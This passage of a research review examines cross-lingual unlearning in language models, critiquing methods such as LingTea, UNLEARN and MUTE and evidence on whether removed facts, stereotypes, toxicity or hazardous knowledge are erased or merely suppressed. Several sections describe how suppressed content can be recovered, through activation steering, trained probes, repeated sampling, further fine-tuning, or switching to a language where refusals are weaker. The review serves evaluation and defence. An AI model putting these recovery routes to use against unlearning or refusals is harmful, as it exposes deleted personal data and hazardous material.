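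The scoring mostly rewards over-suppression. A lower probability for the right answer always counts as better, as does a higher value on any of the four versions of the knowledge separability score. Only the privacy leakage measure penalises a model for overshooting the reference model. On this measure, LingTea came first in 7 of 12 experiments in the removal languages and 8 of 12 in the held-out languages, a smaller lead than the totals suggest.

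The comparison was also uneven, because gradient ascent and NPO ran without any retain data but had to meet the same 90 per cent target for retained facts as the other methods. Without retain data to protect those facts, a method has to stop early. Of the three methods compared with LingTea, only gradient difference was therefore tested on similar terms.

In the held-out languages, the gap between a tested model and the reference model is also hard to interpret. Hwang and colleagues trained the reference model on the retained people in all eight languages of a setting, while the tested models were trained on them in only four. The reference model is therefore much more accurate on the retained facts in Spanish or Urdu than any tested model could be, and it separates them from the removed facts more easily. Even a model with perfect removal might score below it on separability. This shouldn't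 affect the order of the methods much.

### UNLEARN: taking a direction out of the weights

Tyler Lizzo and Larry Heck developed UNLEARN, which looks for the part of a model's weights that encodes the unwanted answers and subtracts it, instead of training the model against those answers. They also tested the method across languages, in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, and have a patent application on modifying models for specific tasks.

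The method first trains the model on the forget examples and records how the weights change. It then does the same with unrelated control tasks to show which changes have nothing to do with the content to be removed. Comparing the two gives a small set of directions, known as a subspace, that is specific to the forget examples. Finally, a step called projection removes the part of the model's weights that lies along those directions.

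The paper only outlines the calculation, but an invented case with two weights illustrates the geometry. Suppose the weights are (3, 4), the forget examples change them in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the control tasks change them in the direction (1, 0). Projecting out the forget direction as it stands gives

$$(3,4)-(3\times0.6+4\times0.8)\,(0.6,0.8)=(3,4)-5\,(0.6,0.8)=(0,0)$$

This also wipes out the first weight, which the control tasks need. The remedy is to subtract from the forget direction the part it shares with the control direction, which leaves (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) once rescaled to length 1. Projecting out that direction instead gives

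$$(3,4)-4\,(0,1)=(3,0)$$

so the first weight survives. In a real model, the same step has to separate the removed authors from everything else across billions of weights.

Lizzo and Heck translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and added Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters. With the English original, this makes seven variants. They removed 20 of the 200 authors in one variant at a time and compared UNLEARN with six other methods.

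Lizzo and Heck measure success with TOFU's forget quality, a p-value from a test that compares the unlearned model with a reference model. A tiny value means that the two clearly behave differently, while a larger one means only that the test found no clear difference, not that they behave alike. Lizzo and Heck set the threshold at 0.1 and call forgetting above it "statistically significant", although the term ordinarily refers to small p-values. They also write that the comparison is with the original model, but it must be with the reference model, as in TOFU, because the original model scores about $10^{-15}$ in their results and would score 1 if compared with itself.

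The table shows Llama 3 after removal in English. Utility is TOFU's combined score for what the model should keep.

| Method | Utility in English | p-value in English | Utility in Spanish | p-value in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.62 | $2\times10^{-15}$ | 0.59 | $4\times10^{-13}$ |
| Gradient difference | 0.59 | $3\times10^{-25}$ | 0.05 | $4\times10^{-22}$ |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.09 | $6\times10^{-14}$ |
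| FLAT, which uses only forget data | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.42 | $2\times10^{-12}$ |
| UNLEARN | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

In English, the result depends on the threshold. FLAT fails at 0.1 but would pass at 0.05, which Zhang and colleagues use. In Spanish, UNLEARN is far ahead, and no reasonable threshold would change the result.

Oddly, however, gradient difference destroyed Spanish utility and left English utility almost unchanged, although the model had unlearned in English. Farashah and colleagues found roughly the opposite with the same method, which damaged retained facts most in the removal language. Lizzo and Heck don't explain the collapse, and they don't report tuning the standard methods, so some of UNLEARN's lead may come from poorly tuned baselines.

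UNLEARN's results are also less consistent than the paper's conclusions suggest. On Aya 23, the model built for the widest range of languages, the method passed in all six pairings of English, Spanish and Italian, but in only 12 of the 34 pairings of different variants tested. Removal in Hindi script got a p-value of 0.008 in English and less than 0.00001 in Spanish. Removal in Chinese characters didn't pass in any other variant, including Chinese in Latin letters.

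Utility also fell more in languages less similar to English. After removal in English, Aya lost 8 per cent of its utility in English, 19 per cent in Spanish, 35 per cent in Hindi and 46 per cent in Chinese. The degradation is not minimal for a Chinese user, although Lizzo and Heck describe it that way.

Writing the Hindi questions in Latin letters helped in some models. After removal in English, Aya's p-value was 0.04 in Hindi script and 0.15 in Latin letters. The gap was similar in Llama 3 but very small in Llama 4 (0.08 and 0.10). This agrees with the script effect in Xiang and colleagues' experiments, and the spelling of the authors' names could be responsible here too.

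### Removing in every language but one

Lizzo and Heck also ran UNLEARN in every variant except one, then tested the one left out. Unlike Lu and Koehn's 20-language trial, this didn't make the content more available in the omitted language. In Aya, the p-value was 0.29 with English left out and 0.20 with Hindi script left out.

But the removal variants still included Hindi in Latin letters, so the trial didn't leave out Hindi entirely. Using that version alone already gave 0.18 on questions in Hindi script, so the other languages may have added little. The trial also used a different method from Lu and Koehn's, so it is weak evidence about what gradient difference would do.

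Lizzo and Heck report that, for every language left out of the removal, removing in several variants worked better than removing in any other single variant. Their table for Aya has an exception in Spanish, where the p-value was higher after removal in English alone (0.25) than after removal in all the other variants (0.17). But if an unlearned model were identical to its reference, chance would spread its p-values evenly between 0 and 1, so 0.25 isn't evidence of better forgetting than 0.17.

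### The shared part and the parts that belong to one language

UNLEARN produces a separate subspace for each language. Lizzo and Heck extracted what these subspaces share, which they call an interlingua, and projected it out. Every language lost the targeted facts because all the languages relied on the same directions, and utility stayed high. The abstract describes the effect as harm to all languages, meaning the loss of the targeted facts rather than general damage.

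They then did the reverse, removing only the part of one language's subspace that lay outside the overlap. That language lost the facts and a little utility, while the others hardly changed. Shao and colleagues criticize earlier work for not explicitly separating the goal of removing content in every language from that of removing it in one. These two interventions come close to separating them, and they suggest that a developer could choose between the goals by choosing which directions to delete.

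Some of the overlap could come from names and question format rather than language-neutral facts, because all the versions of TOFU have the same fictional authors and the same pattern of questions. Repeating the intervention with facts that don't depend on a person's name would help show whether it does. Finding the overlap requires forget examples in all the languages involved, so this version of the method saves no translation work.

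### MUTE: choosing the layer

If languages share representations only in the middle layers of the network, the choice of which layers to update should matter as much as the unlearning objective. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, tested this with MUTE, a procedure that finds a suitable layer and freezes all the others during unlearning.

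MUTE uses two scores for each layer. The first, centred kernel alignment (CKA), asks whether a model arranges the same questions in the same way in two languages. Let $H_j$ hold the layer's activations for a list of questions in language $j$, one row per question. Then $K_j=H_jH_j^{\top}$ records how similar each question is to every other one, and

$$\text{CKA}(j,k)=\frac{\text{HSIC}(K_j,K_k)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K_j,K_j)\,\text{HSIC}(K_k,K_k)}}$$

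where HSIC measures how closely two such tables of similarities agree. A score of 1 means that the pattern is the same in both languages. MUTE averages the score over all pairs of languages.

The second score measures whether activations cluster by language. It compares sentences with different meanings, subtracting their average similarity across languages from their average similarity within the same language. If unrelated German sentences have an average similarity of 0.70, and unrelated German and Hindi sentences have one of 0.69, the score is 0.01, and the layer hardly distinguishes the two languages.

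A layer qualifies if its CKA is above the model's average and its clustering score is close enough to the lowest score of any layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, layers 8 to 23 qualified. For RMU and SimNPO, Li and colleagues choose the earliest qualifying layer where CKA peaks, which was layer 9.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on exam questions in all seven test languages, then removed high-school chemistry using examples in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The held-out languages were German, French, Hindi and Italian. The retain set covered history and law. The table gives average accuracy when RMU changed different layers.

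| Layer changed | Chemistry, all seven languages | History and law, removal languages | History and law, held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 75% | 69% | 52% |
| 2 | 1% | 47% | 3% |
| 4 | 1% | 62% | 32% |
| 9 | 1% | 65% | 47% |
| 16 | 0% | 67% | 50% |
| 30 | 74% | 69% | 52% |

Changing layer 2 removed the chemistry knowledge and nearly everything else in the held-out languages. Testing history only in English, Spanish and Portuguese would have missed most of that damage. Changing layers 9 and 16 removed the chemistry in all seven languages and kept most of the history and law. Using German, French and Italian as the removal languages gave nearly the same result, so the choice of languages mattered much less for this task than in the TOFU trials.

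These results also count against the idea that RMU carried over poorly to other languages in Skow and colleagues' 174-language benchmark because they applied it too early in the network. Li and colleagues removed the chemistry from German and Hindi even when they intervened at layers 2 and 4. However, they also used three removal languages and had taught the model in every language they tested, and these differences between the studies could matter more.

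Li and colleagues argue that unlearning failed at layer 30 because earlier layers had already retrieved the knowledge. That may be right, but the update seems hardly to have changed the model, since accuracy on history and law was identical before and after in all seven languages. Pushing activations towards a random direction two layers before the output ought to disrupt the answers even if the knowledge remains. A stronger update at layer 30 would show whether depth or strength was the obstacle.

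Chemistry and history are also easy to tell apart. A model that also lost physics and biology would score just as well in the table. TOFU is stricter in this respect, because the retained authors closely resemble the removed ones. Li and colleagues also did not compare the results with a reference model that had learned every subject except chemistry, which would surely get some chemistry questions right.

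The pattern is weaker elsewhere. In Qwen2.5-7B, chemistry accuracy was 16 per cent after changing the chosen layer and 34 per cent after changing a deep one. BLOOM got only 17 per cent of the English chemistry questions right before unlearning, so there was little accuracy to remove. SimNPO gave the best result in Llama, with no correct chemistry answers and 59 per cent on history and law at layer 9. But it also worked at a shallow layer, with 1 per cent on chemistry and 55 per cent on history and law, so the damage from changing early layers depends on the method. SLUG, which makes a single large update, left accuracy at 35 per cent on chemistry and 31 per cent on history and law.

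These trials lack the most useful comparison, which is between changing a single layer and running SimNPO or RMU in its usual form on the same task. Li and colleagues varied the layer for each method, but the only method they used to update the whole network was gradient ascent, which is the most prone to collapse. The experiment therefore shows that some single layers are better to change than others, but not that changing one layer is better than running SimNPO as normal.

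### Cost, and the missing comparison

LingTea needs forget and retain examples in every removal language, and both the starting model and the model being trained have to process the retain texts. The computing requirements are manageable, since Hwang and colleagues ran all of μ²-Bench, including the 12-billion-parameter model, on a single A6000 graphics card by training only LoRA weights.

UNLEARN needs additional training runs on the forget examples and the control tasks to find the subspace, although the removal itself is a single calculation. Lizzo and Heck give no running times. MUTE passes parallel questions through the model to score the layers, then trains only one layer, so the update needs less memory. The developer has to judge the tolerance for the clustering score separately for each model by looking at the curves. Li and colleagues didn't always follow their own rule for choosing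 the layer. For SLUG, the rule selects the deepest qualifying layer, which is layer 23 in Llama, but they used layer 20.

No trial has tested any two of the three methods on the same task. Lizzo and Heck cite LingTea but didn't test it, and they wrongly describe it as a set of language-specific adapters. Hwang and colleagues cite both other studies but include neither method in μ²-Bench.

LingTea and UNLEARN were both tested against gradient difference, but their leads over it can't be compared. Gradient difference almost wiped out Spanish utility in Lizzo and Heck's experiment, while in μ²-Bench it left the models' general question-answering scores close to where they had started.

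A fair trial would start from the same taught models, give each method the same forget examples in the same few languages, and stop every run at the same degree of removal. It should also include ordinary SimNPO. Because the methods change different parts of the procedure, the trial could combine them, for instance by applying LingTea's retain loss to the single layer that MUTE selects.

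## Whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed

A model that stops giving a fact may have lost it, or may still hold it without expressing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels of unlearning. At the lowest level, only the model's answers change, which amounts to suppression. At the middle level, the information in the model's activations is weaker, but someone could still recover part of it. At the highest level, neither the answers nor the activations contain anything from the removed data, which amounts to erasure. Only erasure would prevent someone who has the model's weights from recovering the data.

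A model can also fail because unlearning has damaged it. Gradient ascent, for example, made Shao and colleagues' model lose almost all the facts it was supposed to keep. Scoring a model's answers doesn't reliably distinguish these cases, so some researchers have examined the models' internals.

### Answering in the language of learning

Qwen2.5-7B answered better when Xiang and colleagues told it to reply in the language in which it had learned the facts. The table shows how many points this added for each language pair, compared with answering in the language of the question.

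| Facts taught in | English question | Chinese question | German question | Russian question | Turkish question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 29 | 61 | 30 | 27 |
| Chinese | 11 | – | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| German | 33 | 22 | – | 5 | 18 |
| Russian | 20 | 8 | 15 | – | 7 |
| Turkish | 33 | 11 | 22 | 17 | – |

The instruction raised scores in all 20 cases, by an average of 20 points. The largest gain was for German questions about facts taught in English. Qwen had scored only 11 on these when answering in German, so it could evidently retrieve many of the facts but not state them in German.

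These gains correlated with the transfer of removal at 0.50 (Pearson) and 0.60 (Spearman, which compares rankings). Xiang and colleagues take this as support for the idea that languages share a representation. But a Pearson correlation of 0.50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation, and similarity between two languages could increase both the gain and the transfer.

These gains appear to come from models tested before unlearning, so they don't show that removed facts came back. Skow and colleagues' benchmark tested models after unlearning, and translating only the question recovered little of the removed knowledge.

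### Comparing activations layer by layer

To find out where in the network unlearning acts, Xiang and colleagues gave a model the same question in two languages, such as English and Turkish. At each layer, they calculated the cosine similarity between the two versions' activations at the last token of the prompt. They did this for the model before and after unlearning, averaging over the questions in the forget set. Even unrelated questions had high similarity, so only the differences between layers and between models are informative.

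In the Qwen model taught in English, the two versions stayed very similar through the early and middle layers, then diverged sharply in the later layers, where the model prepares to write in Turkish. They diverged much less when the model had to answer in English.

Unlearning hardly changed this pattern in the early and middle layers, and differences appeared only in the later ones. When the same question in the same language was compared before and after unlearning, similarity also stayed very high for the first two thirds of the layers, with a somewhat larger drop in Chinese, and then fell. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly changes how the model turns its internal representation into words and leaves the underlying knowledge largely in place.

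Another of their analyses complicates this account. They plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation and found that, for Chinese questions, the activations from before and after unlearning were clearly separate by layer 10, well before the final layers.

The unlearned model also still differed from the original Qwen, which had never seen any TOFU authors. Xiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the knowledge remained in an altered form. But the unlearned model was supposed to keep its knowledge of the other 198 authors, and a reference model trained on only those authors would probably differ from the original Qwen too. Comparing the unlearned model with that reference model would be more informative.

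### Why similar activations are weak evidence

Suppose a layer has only three activations, which represent the topic of the question, the fact that answers it and the language of the answer. In the taught model, they are (10, 1, 0).

| Change | New activations | Similarity to the taught model |
|---|---|---|
| The fact disappears | (10, 0, 0) | 0.995 |
| The fact stays, but the answer language changes | (10, 1, 10) | 0.71 |

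The similarity barely changes when the fact is lost, but it drops a lot after a change that leaves the fact intact. A real layer has thousands of numbers, and one author's birthplace may affect very few of them. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that similarity doesn't show whether a model is retrieving a fact. The change in the last layers is also expected, because a model about to generate "I'm not sure" has to differ near the output from one about to generate an author's name.

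A model may not be using a fact even if a researcher can decode it from the activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between information that can be decoded from a layer and information that later layers use. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a 2021 test of this distinction by Elazar and colleagues, who removed a property from a model's activations and measured how its behaviour changed. How easily they could decode a property did not correlate with how much it mattered to the task.

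Changing something inside the model and observing the effect is therefore better evidence. Using UNLEARN, Lizzo and Heck deleted the directions that several languages shared, and the model lost the facts in all of those languages.

Another option is model stitching, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as joining part of one model to part of another. Researchers could join the unlearned model's early and middle layers to the taught model's late layers and ask the combined model about the removed authors. They would then repeat the test with the reference model's early and middle layers. If only the first combination answered correctly, the facts would still be in the layers that Xiang and colleagues believe unlearning left unchanged.

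### Reading removed answers from inside the network

A model's activations can contain information that its output layer discards. Suppose three possible next words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a change in the activations adds 5 to each. The probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between the scores. Information stored in that change would not show up in the model's answers.

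Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, looked for such hidden information in models that had unlearned English material. At each layer, they trained a probe, a separate output layer, to produce the removed answers from the activations. They used 80 per cent of the forget questions for training and the rest for testing.

When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 gave the right year, 2005. On TOFU, the probes recovered more than the models' own answers revealed for almost every method. RMU had done well in earlier tests, where simpler probes only had to choose between multiple-choice options, but it leaked substantially when the probe could write freely.

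However, TOFU's forget set has 20 questions about each author, so a probe could learn an author's genre from one question and use it to answer another. Running the same probe on a reference model would show how much of the apparent leakage comes from this overlap between questions.

Models whose answers suggest equally complete unlearning can also differ internally. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) compared methods at the point where the models no longer output any of the removed content, and found that the amount of related information in the activations depended on the method. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that unlearning in classifiers mainly changed the final layer, while the layers below still represented the forgotten classes.

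These results are relevant to MUTE, which Li and colleagues say removes knowledge from the model rather than just suppressing it. They used forget examples in three languages and tested removal in up to 12. They also checked the middle layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to those layers' activations to show which words would result. This can miss information the output layer doesn't use, so a trained probe in each language would be a stricter test. Such probes would be especially useful for the version of MUTE based on RMU, given RMU's results with Reisizadeh and colleagues' probes.

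### Restoring removed facts

Xiang and colleagues restored about half of the removed knowledge in Qwen and 90 per cent in Gemma by changing the models' activations while they answered, without retraining them or giving them the removed answers. Random changes of the same size restored much less. Changes based only on English questions also restored facts in the other four languages, which suggests that the suppression works partly the same way across languages.

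This is stronger evidence of suppression than the similarity scores, because the answers had to come from information still in the model. The main experiments used models trained to say "I don't know", which is close to suppression by design. But the intervention also restored facts in Gemma after gradient ascent and NPO, which don't train the model to refuse.

The figures of 50 and 90 per cent are upper bounds, because Xiang and colleagues chose the intervention's strength and other settings using the forget set. An attacker without the answers would find it harder to choose the best settings. Some of the recovery may also come from guessing. A refusal scores close to zero, so a change that only stopped the refusals would raise the score whenever the model guessed correctly. The reference model's score would show how much guessing contributes, though guessing is unlikely to explain a 90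 per cent recovery of invented names and details.

A model may also be able to infer a forgotten fact from related knowledge, a problem that *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) considers. For example, a model that has forgotten an author's nationality may still infer it from where she was born and where her parents lived. The proposed method maps these connections and removes a small set of supporting facts to break every chain of inference leading to the target fact. This is more thorough than erasing only the target, but it also removes facts that nobody asked the developer to delete.

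### Passing a test and protecting privacy

In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (October 2026), Lizzo and Heck argue that a model can pass an unlearning benchmark while the information remains available in other ways. They use "access path" for any way of getting at a fact, such as a translation, a rewording, another script or a deliberate attack.

One proposal is to test unlearning at three levels. The first uses the original forget questions, which is the current practice. The second changes the wording, language, script or medium of those questions without changing their meaning. The third uses deliberate attempts to recover the knowledge, such as extraction prompts or further training.

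Their own evidence is at the second level and comes from their earlier study, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*. The table shows p-values for Llama 3 after unlearning with UNLEARN. A value above 0.1 counts as a pass.

| Question language | After removal in English | After removal in Hindi script |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.002 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.00004 |
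| Italian | 0.249 | 0.0000009 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.090 |
| Hindi script | 0.040 | 0.154 |

If a developer removed the facts in English, the model would pass in four versions and fail in Hindi script. Poor translation is unlikely to be the main cause of that failure, because bilingual reviewers approved 96.5 per cent of a sample of 400 Hindi-script examples.

But failing the test doesn't show that anyone could still get the facts from the model. The test only detects a difference from the reference model, which could also come from removing too much or from general damage. After removal in English, Llama 3's utility in Hindi script fell from 0.41 to 0.28. The model also fails only narrowly, with a p-value of 0.040, compared with about $10^{-16}$ before unlearning. The results support the claim that passing in one language doesn't guarantee passing in another. To show the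 stronger claim that the facts remain accessible, Lizzo and Heck would need to measure how often the model still gives them.

Lizzo and Heck consider the objection that a fixed test is a reasonable standard when broader testing takes too many resources. They reply that such a test justifies only a claim about the benchmark, which seems right. A developer can still use a fixed test, but shouldn't present the result as proof of deletion. Lizzo and Heck also accept that even much broader testing can't certify that information is unrecoverable.

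### When suppression may be enough

People who can use a model only through a website or another interface can't read or change its activations, so they couldn't use Xiang and colleagues' method to restore facts. A developer who offers only this kind of access might reasonably decide that suppression is enough.

Those users can still change the language, script and wording of a question, and they can ask it repeatedly. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' TOFU tests, a model unlearned with NPO scored 18.6 for leakage with one answer and 75.9 with 64 sampled answers, compared with 26.7 and 84.3 before unlearning. A reference model would also guess some answers correctly in 64 attempts, so not all of this leakage is retained knowledge. Suppression is adequate behind an interface only if it holds up when users vary and repeat their questions. A provider that lets customers fine-tune the model also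 needs to test whether further training restores the content.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the copies, and anyone with enough computing power can train the model further. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that a model could match the reference model's behaviour perfectly and still have hidden abilities that fine-tuning easily restored. The usual definition of success, matching the reference model's answers, is therefore too weak for a model with public weights.

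### Removal that lasts

Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, PARS, trains the model against the probes, so that removed answers become harder to read from its activations. On TOFU, the leakage score was 13.0 after PARS and 18.6 after NPO. Once the models were trained further on a few of the removed examples, both scored 20.4. PARS did better on news articles. After such training, its score for repeating passages was 26.8, compared with 41.3 for SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. Its score for recalling facts was 45.3, compared with 50.1 for SAM. The PARS scores are 35 and 10 per cent lower than SAM's, but Reisizadeh and colleagues claim reductions of 61 and 19 per cent.

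*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports a stronger result from training a new model to imitate the unlearned one. The new model doesn't inherit the weights that may still hold the content, and it relearned harmful abilities at about the same rate as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. Distillation takes more compute than ordinary unlearning, but many developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models.

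Developers can also filter the content out of the training data from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models treated with the best methods applied after training. *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with active suppression during pretraining, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous content. The knowledge was harder to reacquire than after filtering alone or later unlearning, though the largest model had only a billion parameters. Neither approach helps with a deletion request that arrives after the model is finished.

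*Co-LMLM* (2026) keeps facts in an external memory, so a developer can handle later requests by deleting the relevant entries without changing the weights. The model passed TOFU's forgetting test and kept its utility. But the developer has to build the model this way from the beginning, and if the memory contains entries about a person in several languages, the developer has to delete each of them.

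Among these attempts at lasting removal, only Li and colleagues' includes a test of whether the same knowledge is gone in several languages. Filtering could easily miss content in some languages, as the hypothetical filter did in Lu and Koehn's false-news experiment. Retraining a model on removed content in one language, such as German, might also restore it in another, such as English, even if it had seemed securely gone there. To test this, researchers would have to retrain the unlearned model in one language at a time, ask about the content in all the others, and compare how quickly the content returns with how quickly a reference model first learns it.

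## Removing stereotypes, toxicity and hazardous knowledge

In most experiments so far, researchers planted the content before removing it, so they knew which languages it came from and could train a reference model without it. A developer who wants to remove a stereotype, or knowledge that could help someone grow a pathogen, has neither advantage. The model learned this content in pretraining, from unlisted documents in an unknown mix of languages. Lu and Koehn's advice to include the origin language is hard to follow when there could be dozens of origin languages. Without a reference model, researchers also need another standard for success, and they have used different ones for stereotypes, toxic language and hazardous knowledge.

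### Stereotypes in ten languages

In the second half of their study, Farashah and colleagues tried to remove stereotypes about nationality from Aya-Expanse 8B. They wrote multiple-choice questions based on SeeGULL, an English dataset that links people from 178 countries with attributes such as "wealthy", and translated them into the same ten languages as their fictional facts. One question mentions a wealthy person and asks who that person is. The options are South Korean (the stereotyped answer), Liberian, Algerian, Cocos Island and "Unknown".

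The "Unknown" option takes the place of a reference model. The question doesn't indicate the person's nationality, so "Unknown" is correct regardless of the model's training data. Training made the stereotyped answers less likely and "Unknown" more likely. A KL term also kept the model close to its original predictions on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions. Without this term, the model tended to give neutral answers to unrelated questions too.

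Removing stereotypes in English substantially reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages, both with gradient difference plus KL and with NPO. Removing them in another language often reduced stereotyped answers across languages too, by varying amounts. The paper presents the rates only as bar charts. The NPO result is surprising because NPO had barely affected other languages when the same team used it on fictional facts. Farashah and colleagues still conclude that unlearning is predominantly language-specific, which fits their results on facts better than their results on stereotypes.

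Unlearning therefore seems to transfer across languages more widely for stereotypes than for facts, but this may be because the neutral training answer was the same for every question. The model could have learned to choose "Unknown" for any question of this form without changing what it associates with South Koreans. That behavior would transfer easily to other languages, where the questions have the same form.

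Questions whose right answer isn't "Unknown" would help to check this. If a question first stated that the wealthy person was Algerian, a model that still chose "Unknown" would have learned to avoid the question. The KL term makes this less likely, but TruthfulQA is an English dataset, and Farashah and colleagues don't mention translating it. Multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of how a model writes freely. A model that reliably picks "Unknown" might still make the rich character in a story South Korean.

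The effect was most consistent in Japanese, where the share of neutral answers rose substantially in nearly every run, whichever language the researchers used for removal. They suggest that the model's representation of Japanese lies close to the shared features that drive stereotyped answers. However, perplexity on ordinary Japanese text also rose significantly in every case, so removal may have done some general damage to the model's Japanese. A model that struggled with a question might choose the option that training had favoured.

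Languages are also hard to compare because Aya gave stereotyped answers at different rates in different languages before unlearning, and a language with few such answers has less room to improve. Farashah and colleagues acknowledge that these differences make it hard to tell how far the unlearning itself spread.

The translated questions also cover a limited set of stereotypes. Native speakers checked samples of 100 items and found the translations accurate, but Hindi speakers may not hold the stereotypes that were translated. Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues argue in *SeeGULL Multilingual* that tests should reflect the stereotypes common in each language community, though collecting these is expensive. The ten-language trial shows that a model can stop repeating stereotypes from an English dataset when asked in Hindi, but it didn't test stereotypes that the model learned from Hindi text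 and that the English dataset lacks.

Some of the same researchers began with a smaller workshop study, *Unlearning Geo-Cultural Stereotypes in Multilingual LLMs* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025). They used an adapted version of SeeGULL in English, French and Hindi with two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya-Expanse 8B. They described their findings as preliminary and considered whether unlearning in one language could worsen bias in another. The later study covers more languages but only Aya, so the wide transfer it found may not hold for Llama.

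### English training against toxic language

Two years before the ten-language stereotype study, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) reported evidence in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* that English training could change a model's behaviour in other languages. They used DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, to train models to prefer the non-toxic one. They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, in 17 languages. Some were professional translations, and others were written to provoke toxicity specific to a culture.

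Each model generated 25 short continuations of every prompt, and an automatic tool, Perspective API, scored them for toxicity. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, and the continuations' perplexity under a separate multilingual model. All figures are averages over the 17 languages.

| Model | Toxic at least once, before | Toxic at least once, after | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after |
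|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

In one example, the prompt was a Spanish death threat against gay people. Before training, mGPT continued it with an insult. Afterwards, it closed the quotation and continued in the style of a news report.

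Toxicity fell more in the two smallest models, probably because the researchers trained all the weights in those models. In the larger ones they trained less than 2 per cent, using a form of LoRA. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li, Yong and Bach suggest that mGPT's representations of these languages are less closely aligned with English because it was trained on less text in them.

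The effect on general ability is less clear. The continuations became less fluent and, in the larger models, less varied. BLOOM 7.1B's scores on three knowledge and reasoning tests changed by less than 1 point in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese. But its scores on one of these tests, MMLU, were only 27 to 29 per cent before training, and guessing among the four options gives 25 per cent, so that test could hardly have shown a loss.

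To explain the transfer, Li, Yong and Bach looked at the part of each layer known as the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Its output for an activation vector $x$ is a sum over neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_j a_j\,v_j,\qquad a_j=\sigma(k_j\cdot x)$$

The key vector $k_j$ detects a pattern in the input, and σ is the layer's activation function. The resulting activation, $a_j$, sets how strongly the neuron adds its value vector $v_j$ to the output. The researchers found value vectors that made toxic words more likely in several languages at once, and found that the same key vectors responded to toxic prompts in different languages. Training in English weakened the activations, which reduced these neurons' contribution to toxic words in the other languages too.

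DPO suppresses a model's ability to produce toxic text without erasing it. Earlier work on English, which Li, Yong and Bach build on, found that trained models keep this ability but learn to avoid activating the neurons responsible. Someone with access to the weights might therefore reverse the change in many languages at once. Xiang and colleagues did something similar with suppressed facts, using changes based on English questions to restore answers in four other languages.

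Li, Yong and Bach also found that transfer to a language correlated with performance on bilingual sentence retrieval, which tests whether a model's representation of a sentence is closest to that of its translation. Skow and colleagues later used much the same idea in COVER, their method for choosing which languages to use when removing facts.

### Why a behaviour may transfer better than a fact

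A model can use the same few neurons to produce toxic text on any topic, while recalling an author's birthplace depends on a link between a particular name and a particular city. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* suggests that the weights used for a fact in two languages may overlap only partly. A general behaviour such as toxicity may rely more on weights shared between languages than a fact does.

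The studies also differ in the amount and variety of their training data. Li, Yong and Bach used more than 24,000 pairs of continuations, while Farashah and colleagues removed fictional facts with 40 questions about two authors. Thousands of varied examples make it easier for a model to learn a general change than to memorise exceptions. The toxicity and stereotype trials also trained the model towards a better answer, instead of only penalising a bad one.

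Removing a behaviour is also held to a lower standard than removing a piece of information. The fall in toxic continuations from 57 to 23 per cent in Aya is a real improvement for users. If a model still gave out a supposedly deleted phone number in 23 per cent of conversations, the deletion would have failed. This difference in standards accounts for some of the apparent advantage of behaviours.

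Li, Yong and Bach contrast their results with earlier studies in which training models to refuse malicious instructions carried over poorly to low-resource languages and even to Chinese. To refuse, a model must recognise what a request is for, which may be harder in a language it handles less well. People trying to get around refusals can also choose whichever language works best, so one weak language matters more than it would in an average over 17 languages.

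### Hazardous knowledge outside English

Hazardous knowledge is hard to remove for the reasons that apply to facts and those that apply to behaviours. It consists of many separate facts and procedures that the model learned in pretraining, and a determined user can search for a language in which they are still available.

The usual test is WMDP, the benchmark released with RMU. According to *ICCU* (2026), developers can apply unlearning directly to an existing model because it already contains much of the material. *ICCU* lists 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, fewer in total than the version described earlier.

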